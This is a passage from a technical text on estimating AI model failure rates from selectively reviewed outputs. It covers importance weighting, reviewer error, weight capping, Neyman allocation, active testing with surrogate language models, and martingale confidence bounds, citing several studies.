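*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated several kinds of selection with 10,000 cases and a model whose predicted risks were exactly right. The model's true accuracy and positive predictive value (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) were both 0.75. The table gives the unweighted results.

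| Labels that the evaluator sees | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mostly cases that are hard to predict | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Mostly cases that are easy to predict | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All negatives, half of the positives | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| All positives, half of the negatives | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Accuracy stayed correct in the last two rows only because the model was equally accurate on positives and negatives. The same two kinds of selection made the correct risk predictions look too high or too low. Weighting by the true selection probabilities corrected every measure, even where selection depended on the label. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) proves an error bound, valid at any sample size, for an extreme case in which only positives ever get labels. Both results require the true selection probabilities, which an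 evaluator rarely has when selection depends on the label.

Queues that show reviewers only flagged outputs violate positivity, since unflagged outputs have no chance of review. Corbin and colleagues studied a medical version of this problem with patient records from Stanford. Their models predicted the results of three laboratory tests and warned clinicians against ordering a test when the result was nearly certain. If clinicians follow the warnings, the easiest cases go untested and have no labels, and the remaining cases make the model look worse than it is. Corbin and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random abnormal result gets a higher score than a random normal one. The unweighted AUROC was up to 20% too low, and they warn that an error this large could lead a hospital to abandon a model that works.

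Their remedy is to withhold a random share of the alerts, such as 5%, and give those cases a weight of 20. If a clinician overrides an alert and orders the test anyway, the evaluator ignores the result, because the decision to override may depend on facts about the patient that aren't in the records. In the simulations, the weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold. Withholding alerts leads to some unnecessary tests, but withholding fewer makes the estimate less precise. A review queue can do the same by adding a random share of unflagged outputs.

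### The label must be right

Weighting corrects for which outputs get reviewed, but not for wrong verdicts. If reviewers fail a share α of the good outputs and pass a share β of the failures, the estimate of the failure rate θ averages (1 − β)θ + α(1 − θ) under any sampling plan. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the estimate by subtracting α and dividing by 1 − α − β. For the earlier reviewer who rated a model with 80% accuracy at 78% (α = 0.05, β = 0.1), this recovers the true rate but widens the margin of error by a factor of 1/0.85.

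Large weights also magnify individual reviewer mistakes. With 1,200 draws, one good output wrongly marked as a failure moves a uniform estimate by 0.08 percentage points. If that output has weight 20, it moves the estimate by 1.7 points. Low floors seemed acceptable earlier because the large weights mostly multiplied zeros, but reviewer errors turn some of those zeros into ones. Suppose 90% of a pool is good outputs sampled at a floor of 0.05, and reviewers wrongly fail 1% of them. These mistakes add 0.9 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.18 to the average squared weighted loss, compared with 0.009 under uniform sampling.

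A second reviewer should check the heavily weighted outputs, whatever the first verdict was. Rechecking only the ones marked as failures would correct false failures but leave missed ones in place, which would push the estimate down.

Reviewers may also make more mistakes as the model improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who chooses how hard to check an AI's answer, which is wrong with probability p. In their simplest case, effort e costs e²/2 and catches a wrong answer with probability e, and otherwise the worker accepts the AI's answer. If the employer pays R for each correct final answer, effort raises the expected payment by Rpe, because it matters only when the AI is wrong. The worker's best choice is therefore e = Rp. To keep effort at 0.8, the employer must pay 8 units per correct answer when p = 0.1 and 80 when p = 0.01. Yin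 and colleagues prove that payments linear in accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Other payment rules based only on accuracy, including random spot checks, also require payments that grow without limit as p falls.

Measured failure rates can therefore exaggerate improvement. If the payment stays at 8 while the true failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, effort drops from 0.8 to 0.08. The measured failure rate then falls from 8% to 0.08%, a hundredfold drop, although the true rate fell only tenfold.

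Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, in which the employer plants an AI error and pays a bonus for catching it. The reviewer's effort then depends on how common the sentinels are and how large the bonus is, rather than on p. Their estimator divides each correction by both the probability of review and the probability that the reviewer catches an error. It is unbiased if the evaluator knows the catch probability, but a relative error in that probability affects the estimate as much as one in the sampling propensity. The confidence interval is asymptotic. On survey and protein data, the method reached the same interval width with about 80% and 70% less money than the alternatives. However, these experiments took the reviewers' behaviour from the model itself, so they don't show how real reviewers would respond.

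### Capping and rescaling large weights

When all four conditions hold, a few large weights can still make the estimate too erratic to use. Capping replaces every inclusion probability below a threshold c with c in the weight, so that no weight exceeds 1/c. A reviewed output with π_i < c then contributes l_i/c, which averages l_i π_i/c instead of l_i. The bias is

−(1/N) Σ l_i (1 − π_i/c), summed over outputs with π_i < c.

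For losses it is never positive, so capping understates the failure rate.

Another common correction, used by Sawade and colleagues, is self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights. The estimate becomes Σ s_i l_i/π_i divided by Σ s_i/π_i. It always lies between 0 and 1, and the estimated failure and success rates add up to 1. It is no longer exactly unbiased, because the denominator varies with the sample, but the bias shrinks roughly as 1/n.

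The table shows the results of both corrections for the earlier pool of ten outputs with two failures, one of them unflagged, and for the pool of a thousand copies of it. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points. The self-normalised figures for the small pool leave out rounds with no reviews.

| Estimate | Average, 10 outputs | Typical error | Average, 10,000 outputs | Typical error |
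|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 20% | 20.6 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Capped at c = 0.4 | 15% | 12.2 | 15% | 5.0 |
| Self-normalised | 24.7% | 25.2 | 20% | 0.62 |

Capping improves the estimate for the small pool, where variance dominates. It makes the estimate for the large pool much worse, because the bias of five points remains after the variance has almost gone. The evaluator can't calculate this bias in advance because it depends on the losses. Setting every loss to 1 in the formula gives an upper limit on the bias of 40 points here, and a guaranteed interval has to extend upwards by that much unless other evidence limits the failures among low-propensity outputs.

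The cap should therefore loosen as reviews accumulate. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025) show in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* that bias and variance both approach zero as n grows if the largest allowed weight grows without bound but more slowly than n. In one of their simulations, with 50,000 samples from a distribution far from the target, the best cap reduced the mean squared error from about 0.01 to 0.0008. When the two distributions were closer, the best cap only halved the error.

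Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, shrink the weights smoothly instead. One version replaces a weight w with

w / (1 − λ + λw),

which never exceeds 1/λ and leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 2 becomes 1.8 and a weight of 20 becomes 6.9. The bias is at most λ times the average squared weight. The smooth formula has a derivative everywhere, which helps people who train a model on weighted data but makes little difference to an evaluator who only reports an average.

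### Bounds for heavy-tailed weights

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities require an upper bound on the weights. In theory, weights can be unbounded and still have a finite average square. A finite pool with positive propensities always has a largest weight, but it may be so large that the resulting intervals exclude no possible value. The evaluator can then use Chebyshev's inequality with M, the average squared weight of a draw, which earlier replaced the variance in Bernstein's inequality. This gives a half-width of √(M/(nδ)) at any sample size. However, the interval widens quickly as δ shrinks, and going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes it about seven times as wide.

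No better general bound exists for plain weights. Metelli and colleagues construct cases in which the error reaches √((M − 1)/(eδn)) with probability at least δ, because a single draw with a huge weight distorts the estimate. They show that the error can be just as large with self-normalised weights, up to a constant factor.

They also prove a minimax lower bound, a limit on what any estimator can guarantee against the worst case. For outcomes between −1 and 1, M of at least 3 and δ below 1/4, some case exists in which the error is at least

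√(M ln(1/δ) / (6n))

with probability at least δ, provided that n is at least ln(1/δ). For losses between 0 and 1 the limit is half as large. The proof uses a group of items so rarely drawn that the sample misses it entirely with probability 2δ. All outcomes outside the group are 0, and those inside are either all positive or all negative. A sample that misses the group looks the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least the group's contribution in one of them.

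Capped weights come within a constant factor of this limit. Liang and colleagues derive the cap that minimizes their error bound. When M is finite, the largest allowed weight is √(3nM/ln(2/δ)), and with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

2.57 √(M ln(2/δ) / n).

Metelli and colleagues prove a similar bound for their smoothed weights. Because δ is now inside a logarithm, high confidence costs much less.

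For example, suppose that 0.1% of the outputs in a pool are each a thousandth as likely to be drawn as they would be under uniform sampling. Then M is about 2 and the largest weight is 1,000. The table shows half-widths for 1,200 draws.

| Method | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, plain weights | Over 1 | Over 1 | Over 1 |
| Chebyshev, plain weights | 0.18 | 0.41 | Over 1 |
| Best cap | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
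| Bernstein, after mixing in 10% uniform draws | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

At 95% confidence, capping the weights gives a slightly worse guarantee than Chebyshev's inequality, and it gives a better one only at higher confidence levels. Mixing in uniform draws gives a better guarantee than either method at all these levels. Capping is therefore mainly useful for data already collected under a bad sampling plan.

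### Effective sample size and the failure of reweighted text

Analysts often judge weights by their effective sample size, or ESS:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where the sums run over the n weights drawn. Equal weights give n, and one dominant weight gives a value near 1. The usual reading is that the weighted sample is about as informative as ESS unweighted observations.

The formula uses only the weights in the sample, not the losses. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that its value never falls below 1, even if the estimate has infinite variance, and never exceeds n, even if selective sampling beats uniform sampling. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves a related weakness of checks based on the estimated variance. With high probability, such a check passes by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however poorly the sampling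 distribution matches the target.

Outputs that the sample missed cannot lower the ESS. Suppose each output in one fifth of a pool is 100,000 times less likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling, and the rest are equally likely to be drawn. A sample of 1,200 draws has a 99.8% chance of including none of the outputs in that fifth. If it includes none, all the drawn weights are equal and the ESS is 1,200, its maximum, although the sample contains no information about a fifth of the pool. The average drawn weight would show the problem, because it would be 0.8 instead of 1, but rescaling all the weights by the same factor changes neither the ESS nor a self-normalised estimate.

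Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report this kind of problem with logged text in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They tried to estimate how well four configurations would perform from theLLM responses of a separate logging model, Llama 3.3 70B, to 4,961 prompts, without using new responses from those configurations. They weighted each logged response by its probability under the configuration being evaluated divided by its probability under the logging model. For one configuration, these weights spanned about 130 orders of magnitude. Every configuration except a clone of the logging model had an ESS below 1% of the sample size.

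They then smoothed the weights using an automatic judge's scores, which raised the ESS to between 82% and 99%. The estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The high ESS may be a sign of the problem, because an ESS of 95% means that the weights are nearly equal. Each configuration's estimate then stays close to the plain average of the logged responses and contains little information about that configuration.

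Landesberg and Narayan identify two causes. One is that the recorded probabilities were unreliable. The clone used the same model and prompt as the logger, so all its weights should have been 1, but its ESS before smoothing was only 26%. They suspect differences in how the text was split into tokens, or random variation in the API.

Their other explanation is poor coverage. For each configuration, they define a region of typical responses that contains a share A = 0.9 of its own output, and measure the share B of logged responses that fall inside it. Apart from the clone, B was between 19% and 49%. They prove that the standard error is at least

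(σ A / √(Bn)) √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest noise in the outcomes within the region and χ² measures how differently the two models distribute their responses inside it. They report that limited overlap multiplied the standard error by 24 to 61. Coverage in the narrow sense explains little of this, since A/√B is only between 1.3 and 2.1. Most of the penalty must come from the mismatch inside the region.

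Selective review avoids both causes if the pool contains the evaluated model's own outputs and the evaluator sets the propensities. The evaluator also doesn't need to rely on a sample's ESS, because M can be calculated from the whole pool before any review. In the example with the neglected fifth, M is about 20,000, so the plan's effective sample size, n/M, is 0.06 reviews instead of 1,200.

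## Which outputs should be reviewed most often?

Every plan with positive, correctly recorded propensities gives an estimate that is right on average, so an evaluator can choose the one with the lowest variance. For draws with replacement, that plan draws each output with probability proportional to its loss if the evaluator knows the losses, or to the square root of its expected squared loss if the evaluator can only predict them.

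### The ideal rule

The weighted loss from one draw has variance

(1/N²) Σ l_i² / q(i) − θ²,

and only the sum depends on the draw probabilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ a_i b_i)² ≤ Σ a_i² × Σ b_i² for any two lists of numbers. Setting a_i = l_i/√q(i) and b_i = √q(i), and using the fact that the draw probabilities add up to 1, gives

(Σ l_i)² ≤ Σ l_i² / q(i).

The two sides are equal when a_i is proportional to b_i, which means q(i) is proportional to l_i. Then q(i) = l_i/(Nθ), and the weighted loss l_i/(N q(i)) equals θ on every draw, so the variance is zero and a single label gives θ exactly. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment that used the true losses to set the probabilities.

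Nobody can use the rule in practice, because an evaluator who knew every loss would not need reviews. Treating guessed losses as certain is dangerous, because the rule never selects an output with a loss of 0 for review. If the evaluator wrongly guesses that a failure is a success, that failure can never enter the sample.

### When the loss is only predicted

Let m_i be the expected value of l_i², given what the evaluator knows before any review. Averaging the variance over the possible labels replaces l_i² with m_i in the sum, and the other term still doesn't depend on the draw probabilities. The same inequality now gives

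Σ m_i / q(i) ≥ (Σ √m_i)²,

with equality when q(i) is proportional to √m_i. Yilmaz and colleagues derive an equivalent rule with a Lagrange multiplier.

If losses are 0 or 1, then l_i² = l_i, and m_i is the predicted probability of failure, p_i. The best draw probability is proportional to √p_i, so an output that is 25 times as likely to fail should be drawn five times as often.

Drawing outputs in proportion to p_i is no better than drawing them uniformly, because both make the sum Σ p_i/q(i) equal to N Σ p_i. Drawing in proportion to p_i means reviewing likely failures more often than necessary, and the few failures among outputs unlikely to fail then carry such large weights that they cancel the benefit.

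If a separate coin flip decides whether each output is reviewed, the inclusion probabilities should also be proportional to √m_i, except that none can exceed 1. Yilmaz and colleagues give an algorithm that sets the largest ones to 1 and shares out the rest of the budget. Self-normalised estimates need a different rule, because their error depends on how far each loss is from the mean. For a failure rate, their formula makes q(i) proportional to the square root of

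p_i (1 − θ)² + (1 − p_i) θ²,

with a rough guess in place of θ. At θ = 0.1, a certain success still comes up one ninth as often as a certain failure.

### Neyman allocation

An evaluator who distrusts predictions for single outputs can sort the pool into groups and decide only how many labels each group gets. Suppose group j contains a share W_j of the pool and its losses have standard deviation σ_j. With n_j labels drawn at random from each group, and groups much larger than their samples, the estimate has variance

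Σ W_j² σ_j² / n_j.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with a_j = W_j σ_j/√n_j and b_j = √n_j shows that Σ W_j² σ_j²/n_j is at least (Σ W_j σ_j)²/n. The sum reaches this minimum when n_j is proportional to W_j σ_j. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

When losses are 0 or 1, σ_j is √(p_j(1 − p_j)), where p_j is the failure rate in group j. A group in which every output fails therefore needs hardly any labels, although the square-root rule for single draws would sample it heavily. The rules differ because stratified sampling fixes the number of labels in each group, while draw-by-draw sampling leaves that number random, which adds to the error.

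For example, suppose an automatic check flags 10% of a large pool. Half of the flagged outputs fail, and so do 2% of the others, so θ = 6.8%. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, which makes the products W_j σ_j 0.05 and 0.126. With 200 labels, Neyman allocation gives 57 to the flagged group and 143 to the other. The table compares this allocation with other plans and gives typical errors in percentage points. For the first three plans, the label counts are averages.

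| Plan | Unflagged labels | Flagged labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 180 | 20 | 1.78 |
| Draws in proportion to p_i | 53 | 147 | 1.78 |
| Draws in proportion to √p_i | 129 | 71 | 1.31 |
| Groups, labels in proportion to size | 180 | 20 | 1.46 |
| Groups, equal numbers of labels | 100 | 100 | 1.36 |
| Groups, Neyman allocation | 143 | 57 | 1.24 |

Uniform draws would need about 409 labels to match Neyman allocation with 200.

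The advantage over proportional allocation is

(Σ W_j σ_j² − (Σ W_j σ_j)²) / n,

which is the variance of σ_j across the pool, divided by n. If all groups are about equally mixed, there is nothing to gain. Failure rates between 20% and 80% all give standard deviations between 0.4 and 0.5, so Neyman allocation helps mainly when some large groups almost always succeed or almost always fail. In the audits of GPT-5.5 by Choi and colleagues it barely improved on proportional allocation.

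### Active testing

In 2021, Kossen and colleagues named a procedure active testing. It predicts each item's loss separately, using a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct label.

1. The surrogate gives a probability for each possible label of every item in the pool.
2. The evaluator calculates the loss that the evaluated model would have under each of these labels and averages them using the surrogate's probabilities.
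3. This expected loss, divided by its sum over the pool, becomes the draw probability. The evaluator raises very small probabilities to a floor or mixes in a uniform share.
4. The evaluator draws an item, pays for its label and records the weighted loss.
5. If the budget allows, the evaluator retrains the surrogate on the new label before the next draw.
6. After the last draw, the average of the weighted losses is the estimate. Kossen and colleagues draw without repeats, which requires slightly different weights.

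Suppose the evaluated model assigns probability 0.9 to a film review being positive. Its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, is 0.11 if the review is positive and 2.30 if it is negative. If a surrogate also assigns 0.9 to "positive", the expected loss under its probabilities is 0.33. If it assigns only 0.6, the expected loss is 0.98, so the item is sampled three times as often.

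The best choice is the square root of the expected squared loss rather than the expected loss, and it would make the second item come up only twice as often as the first. For accuracy, where each loss is 0 or 1, drawing in proportion to the expected loss does no better than uniform draws, as the table above shows. Kossen and colleagues nevertheless found gains for accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They drew items without repeats, and their predictions may not have matched the true failure rates, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly.

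Using the evaluated model as its own surrogate takes little extra work, but it is risky because the model assigns a low expected loss to its confident mistakes, which have the highest actual loss. This approach did worse than uniform sampling in a test with an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, because its mistakes differed from the classifier's. Kossen and colleagues also used groups of similar networks as surrogates, and matched the precision of uniform sampling with about a quarter of the labels on simpler image sets and about half on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

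A surrogate can also replace the missing labels. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) contrasts weighted estimates with active surrogate estimators, which predict the loss of every item in the pool and average the predictions. These estimators use labels only to train the surrogate. They avoid large weights, but their error is the average difference between the predicted and true losses, which need not be zero. If the surrogate stays fixed, collecting more labels doesn't change the estimate. In a weighted estimate, a bad surrogate increases the variance but causes no bias. Another family of methods adds weighted corrections to the predictions, so the estimate remains unbiased even when the surrogate is bad.

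### Tests on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label is impractical if it is a large language model, so Berrada and colleagues put labelled examples, usually 50, in the surrogate's prompt and did not update the surrogate afterwards. They evaluated Llama 2 (7 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), either with labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot) or without them (zero-shot).

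| Dataset | Task | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film review | 10,000 |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentence | 6,000 |
| Financial Phrasebank | Positive, neutral or negative news | 2,200 |
| Hate Speech | Hateful or not | 6,000 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 7,000 |

The 32% reduction in squared error is a median over the first four datasets, the Llama configurations, two surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels. It means that the typical error fell by about 18% and that the evaluator would need about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. Results varied widely, and when the larger Llama was the surrogate for its own zero-shot version on Subj, the squared error after 400 labels was 84% lower than with uniform sampling.

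The surrogate can be much smaller than the evaluated model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter one in most cases. It worked even when the draw probabilities depended only on the surrogate's uncertainty, so the large model had to be run only on the selected items.

In one case, the method did much worse than uniform sampling. On SST-2, with the large few-shot Llama as both evaluated model and surrogate, its squared error after 400 labels was 3.4 times as high. Berrada and colleagues found that 67% of the 136 items with the highest losses were mislabeled in the dataset, and removing all 136 eliminated the problem. The model and surrogate probably agreed on the right answer for these items, so their expected loss was low and they were seldom sampled. When one was sampled, the wrong label produced a very high loss, which was then multiplied by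 a weight of up to about 10. The small Llama was a safer surrogate here, with a squared error slightly below that of uniform sampling.

Weak surrogates did less harm. On Subj, the small Llama's predictions of the large few-shot model's losses had about zero correlation with the true losses, and the squared error was 3% to 25% higher than with uniform sampling. On MMLU, the two Llama surrogates raised the squared error for the same model by 30% and 40% after 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues call such failures graceful because the estimates still improved with more labels, but uniform sampling would have been more accurate.

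Two features of the study limit what an evaluator can conclude from it. The log loss has no upper limit, so concentration bounds for losses between 0 and 1 don't apply. And the nominal 95% bootstrap intervals with 88% coverage are for the mean squared error of the estimate, not the model's loss. Their coverage was around 94% in most runs with at least 100 labels, which suggests that the bootstrap is a useful check on whether active testing is working, even without a guarantee.

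### Approximate Neyman allocation for written answers

Active testing did not beat uniform sampling when Liu and colleagues applied it to models that write out their answers. Their own method, from May 2026, again divides the questions into groups. A small surrogate model answers each question ten times. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the question goes into a base group. The rest are split into four equal groups by semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings.

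The true standard deviation in each group is unknown, so the method replaces it with a prediction. If p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one in group h, the number of labels is proportional to

N_h (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75),

with at least one label per group. The estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, for any grouping and any such allocation, because the evaluator samples uniformly within each group.

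The constant 0.75 is large compared with the square root, which never exceeds 0.5. So apart from rounding, no group is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, and no importance weight exceeds 1.67. The table shows how many labels gave the same squared error as uniform sampling.

| Benchmark | Surrogate and evaluated model | Uniform | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
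| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. A separate test on MMLU-Redux measured how much each part of the method contributed. Averaged over five budgets, grouping with proportional allocation reduced the squared error to 91.4% of its level under uniform sampling, the approximate Neyman rule to 83.7%, and Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations to 82.8%. At 100 labels, the approximate rule had a lower error than the version with the true standard deviations (80.7% versus 85.7%), so differences of a few points at a single budget are probably simulation noise.

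A program can check the answers in all four benchmarks. When human reviewers must judge open-ended text, the surrogate's answers are harder to group by meaning, and Liu and colleagues do not resolve that case.

### Choosing grant descriptions for human review

Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested selective review with human labels on short descriptions of grants from US tax filings. The aim was to estimate how many dollars given to universities were for research. Four automatic readers, three of them language models, had classified all 121,070 descriptions, and three people had labelled a sample of 651 and settled their disagreements together. The test simulated review using these existing human labels, revealing each one only after a review plan selected its description.

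Some descriptions cover thousands of grants, so the plan has to consider money as well as uncertainty. If a description stands for m_i dollars and a predictor gives it probability f_i of being about research, the Neyman rule makes its inclusion probability proportional to

m_i √(f_i(1 − f_i)).

The factor f_i(1 − f_i) appears because the estimate uses the labels to correct the predictions, and the expected squared correction is f_i(1 − f_i) if f_i is right.

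In the most realistic test, the evaluator starts with no labels. The first quarter of the descriptions to be labeled are drawn in proportion to their dollars, and their labels train the predictor. For the rest, half of the selection probability follows the Neyman rule and half follows dollars alone. With 100 labels, the typical error was $1.36 billion on a total of $13.85 billion, 42% lower than the $2.35 billion from drawing every description in proportion to dollars without a predictor. That simpler method needed about 200 labels to reach the same error.

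The size of the gain depends on whose judgement counts as correct. When the plan tuned its predictor using only its own first labels, the reduction was again 42% with the jointly agreed labels, but between 9% and 36% with one reader's labels or the majority's. Koomullil measures effort by the number of labels, although three people had to read each description and discuss the disputed ones. A plan that favours uncertain descriptions may select more of the disputed ones, so the saving in working time could be smaller.

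Part of the 42% comes from the predictions rather than the selection. In another replay, every plan used the same predictor, trained on two thirds of the sample. With 100 further labels, the typical error was $0.27 billion under uniform selection, $0.16 billion under the pure Neyman rule, and $0.20 billion under an equal mixture of the two.

### A confidently wrong surrogate

Selective review can do worse than uniform review when the surrogate is sure of itself and wrong. If an item's true probability is p_i and the prediction is f_i, the expected squared correction in Koomullil's estimate is

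p_i(1 − p_i) + (p_i − f_i)².

A plan that relies on the prediction being accurate uses f_i(1 − f_i) instead. For an item with p_i = 1 and f_i = 0.001, the true value is nearly 1, but the plan uses about 0.001. The item is almost never selected for review, and when it is, its weight is very large.

Koomullil tried this with an overconfident predictor. The predictor was a statistical model that combined the automatic readers' votes without any human labels, and most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The table shows typical errors, in billions of dollars, after 100 labels.

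| Selection | Predictor trained on human labels | Overconfident predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman rule alone | 0.80 | 2.39 |
| Half Neyman, half by dollars | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| By dollars alone | 1.26 | 1.31 |

With the overconfident predictor, uniform selection had an error of 1.06, and an equal mixture of uniform selection and the Neyman rule had an error of 1.16. In both cases the mixture removed most of the error added by relying on a bad predictor, but it could not make the predictor useful.

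The pure Neyman rule's nominal 95% intervals were also misleading. With the overconfident predictor, they contained the true total between 46% and 92% of the time, depending on the budget. Wrongly predicted items with tiny inclusion probabilities are usually absent from the sample, so the variance estimate doesn't account for them.

The pool with 10% flagged outputs shows the same effect. Suppose the surrogate estimates that 0.01% of the unflagged outputs are failures when the true rate is 2%. Neyman allocation then gives that group 31 of the 200 labels, and there is a 53% chance that none of the 31 labeled outputs is a failure. The next table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when the evaluator assigns part of the budget in proportion to group size.

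| Proportional share of the budget | Correct prediction (2%) | Wrong prediction (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| All | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Uniform draws without groups have an error of 1.78, so a 10% share is too small here to make up for the wrong prediction. A 50% share is large enough, and it adds only 0.04 points to the error if the prediction is right.

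### How large should the uniform share be?

For draws with replacement, a uniform share τ limits the error from even the worst surrogate at any sample size. Since q(i) is at least τ/N, the average squared weighted loss is at most 1/τ times its value under uniform sampling. As shown earlier, it is also at most 1/(1 − τ) times its value under the preferred probabilities. With τ = 0.5, it is therefore at most twice the smaller of these two values. With τ = 0.1, it can be ten times its value under uniform sampling, which makes the typical error about three times as large when failures are rare.

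These limits apply to the average square, not to the variance, which is smaller by θ². *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) notes that the variance of a mixture can be much larger than that of its best component. Sampling with a nearly perfect surrogate gives almost no variance, and any uniform share adds some. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) makes the same objection to large uniform shares when the preferred distribution is very effective. This matters little to an evaluator with an untested surrogate, because the loss from a large uniform share is small unless the surrogate is exceptionally good.

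Published methods differ a lot in the minimum draw probability they guarantee. Berrada and colleagues set a floor of 0.1/N, a tenth of the uniform probability. Yilmaz and colleagues found that a classifier's own probabilities were too extreme, and replaced each p with 0.9p + 0.05. Under the square-root rule, this step alone keeps every draw probability above 0.23/N. The constant in the method of Liu and colleagues corresponds to a floor of 0.6/N. An evaluator who needs a concentration bound has a further reason to choose a high floor.

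The evaluator can also use data to choose the share of uniform sampling. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use past data or early labels to estimate how large the surrogate's errors are, then look for the mixture of uniform and selective sampling with the lowest predicted variance. Because the error estimates may also be wrong, they choose the mixture with the lowest variance under the worst errors within a set distance of the estimates. On a survey about approval of a presidential candidate, a predictor trained on little data made selective sampling less precise than uniform sampling, but their mixture was more precise than both.

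Li and colleagues prove that the variance is no higher than under either plan alone, but this result holds only as the number of labels approaches infinity and if the estimated share converges to the best one. With a few hundred labels, a share fixed in advance has the firmer guarantee.

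## Does the guarantee survive if the sampling rule learns or review stops early?

Evaluators like to update the draw probabilities as labels come in and to stop reviewing once the interval looks narrow enough. The bounds for fixed sampling plans don't allow either practice. Updating the probabilities is mostly harmless, but stopping early can invalidate an ordinary interval. Evaluators who want to stop early need a different kind of interval that is valid after every label.

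### Why the estimate survives learning

Suppose a pool contains two long outputs, one good and one a failure, and two short outputs that are both good, so θ = 0.25. The first draw is uniform. If it selects the failure, the evaluator suspects long outputs and, for the second draw, gives each long output a probability of 0.4 and each short one 0.1. Otherwise the second draw is also uniform.

The two weighted losses are not independent, but the second averages 0.25 whether it follows a failure or a good output. After a failure, it is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. After a good output, it is 1/(4 × 0.25) = 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0.

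The sampling rule can learn as long as its draw probabilities are predictable, meaning the evaluator sets q_t before seeing label t, using only earlier labels and information available in advance. Given everything that happened before step t, these probabilities are known, so the weighted loss X_t still has mean θ, as it does when the probabilities never change.

The sum of the errors so far is M_t = Σ (X_s − θ) for s = 1, …, t. The next error averages zero given the past, so the expected value of M_t given the past is M_{t−1}. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

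The errors of different steps are also uncorrelated, because the later error averages zero whatever the earlier one was, so their variances add as they would for independent draws. With a floor τ, each step has variance at most θ/τ, and the typical error of the estimate is at most √(θ/(τn)) at any sample size fixed in advance.

A software mistake can easily break predictability. If the program in the example updates its probabilities before it records the weight, it divides the first failure by 0.4 instead of 0.25. The first weighted loss then averages 0.16 instead of 0.25.

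Hoeffding's bound still holds, with one change to its proof. Independence allowed us to multiply the averages of the factors exp(λ(X_t − θ)). For a martingale, we instead average the last factor conditional on the past. This average is at most exp(λ²R²/8) whatever the past was, so we replace the factor with that bound and repeat the step for each earlier factor, working back to the first. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, with the same half-width as before. Bernstein's inequality also holds if σ² is an upper bound on the variance, such as 1/τ, that applies at every step whatever the sampling rule does.

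### When nobody knows the smallest probability in advance

If a learning rule's sampling probabilities stay well above its floor, a bound based on the floor is wider than necessary. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a bound that depends instead on the smallest probability the rule actually used. In their setting, outputs arrive one at a time, and a coin flip with probability P_i decides whether to request the label of output i. P_i may depend on all earlier labels and coin flips.

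Let r be a limit on 1/P_i that the evaluator sets in advance, and let R be 1 divided by the smallest P_i among outputs with a non-zero loss. After N outputs, the weighted estimate differs from the population mean by at most

√(2Rs/N) + √(2s/N) + Rs/(3N)

with probability at least 1 − 2(3 + log₂ r)e^(−s/2), for any s ≥ 0 and any N. The middle term covers the difference between these N outputs and the source. For the pool mean it drops out, and the 3 in the probability becomes a 2.

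The proof for the pool mean has five steps. Let D_i be the weighted loss of output i minus its true loss.

1. Divide each exp(λD_i) by its average given the past. The product of these ratios averages exactly 1, because the last ratio averages 1 whatever came before, and the same argument then removes the one before it.
2. By Markov's inequality, the product reaches e^s with probability at most e^(−s).
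3. The limit of 1/P_i on the size and variance of D_i, noted earlier, also limits the average of exp(λD_i), as in the proof of Bernstein's inequality.
4. If every P_i that matters is at least p, the best λ shows that an overestimate of √(2s/(pN)) + s/(3pN) or more has probability at most e^(−s).
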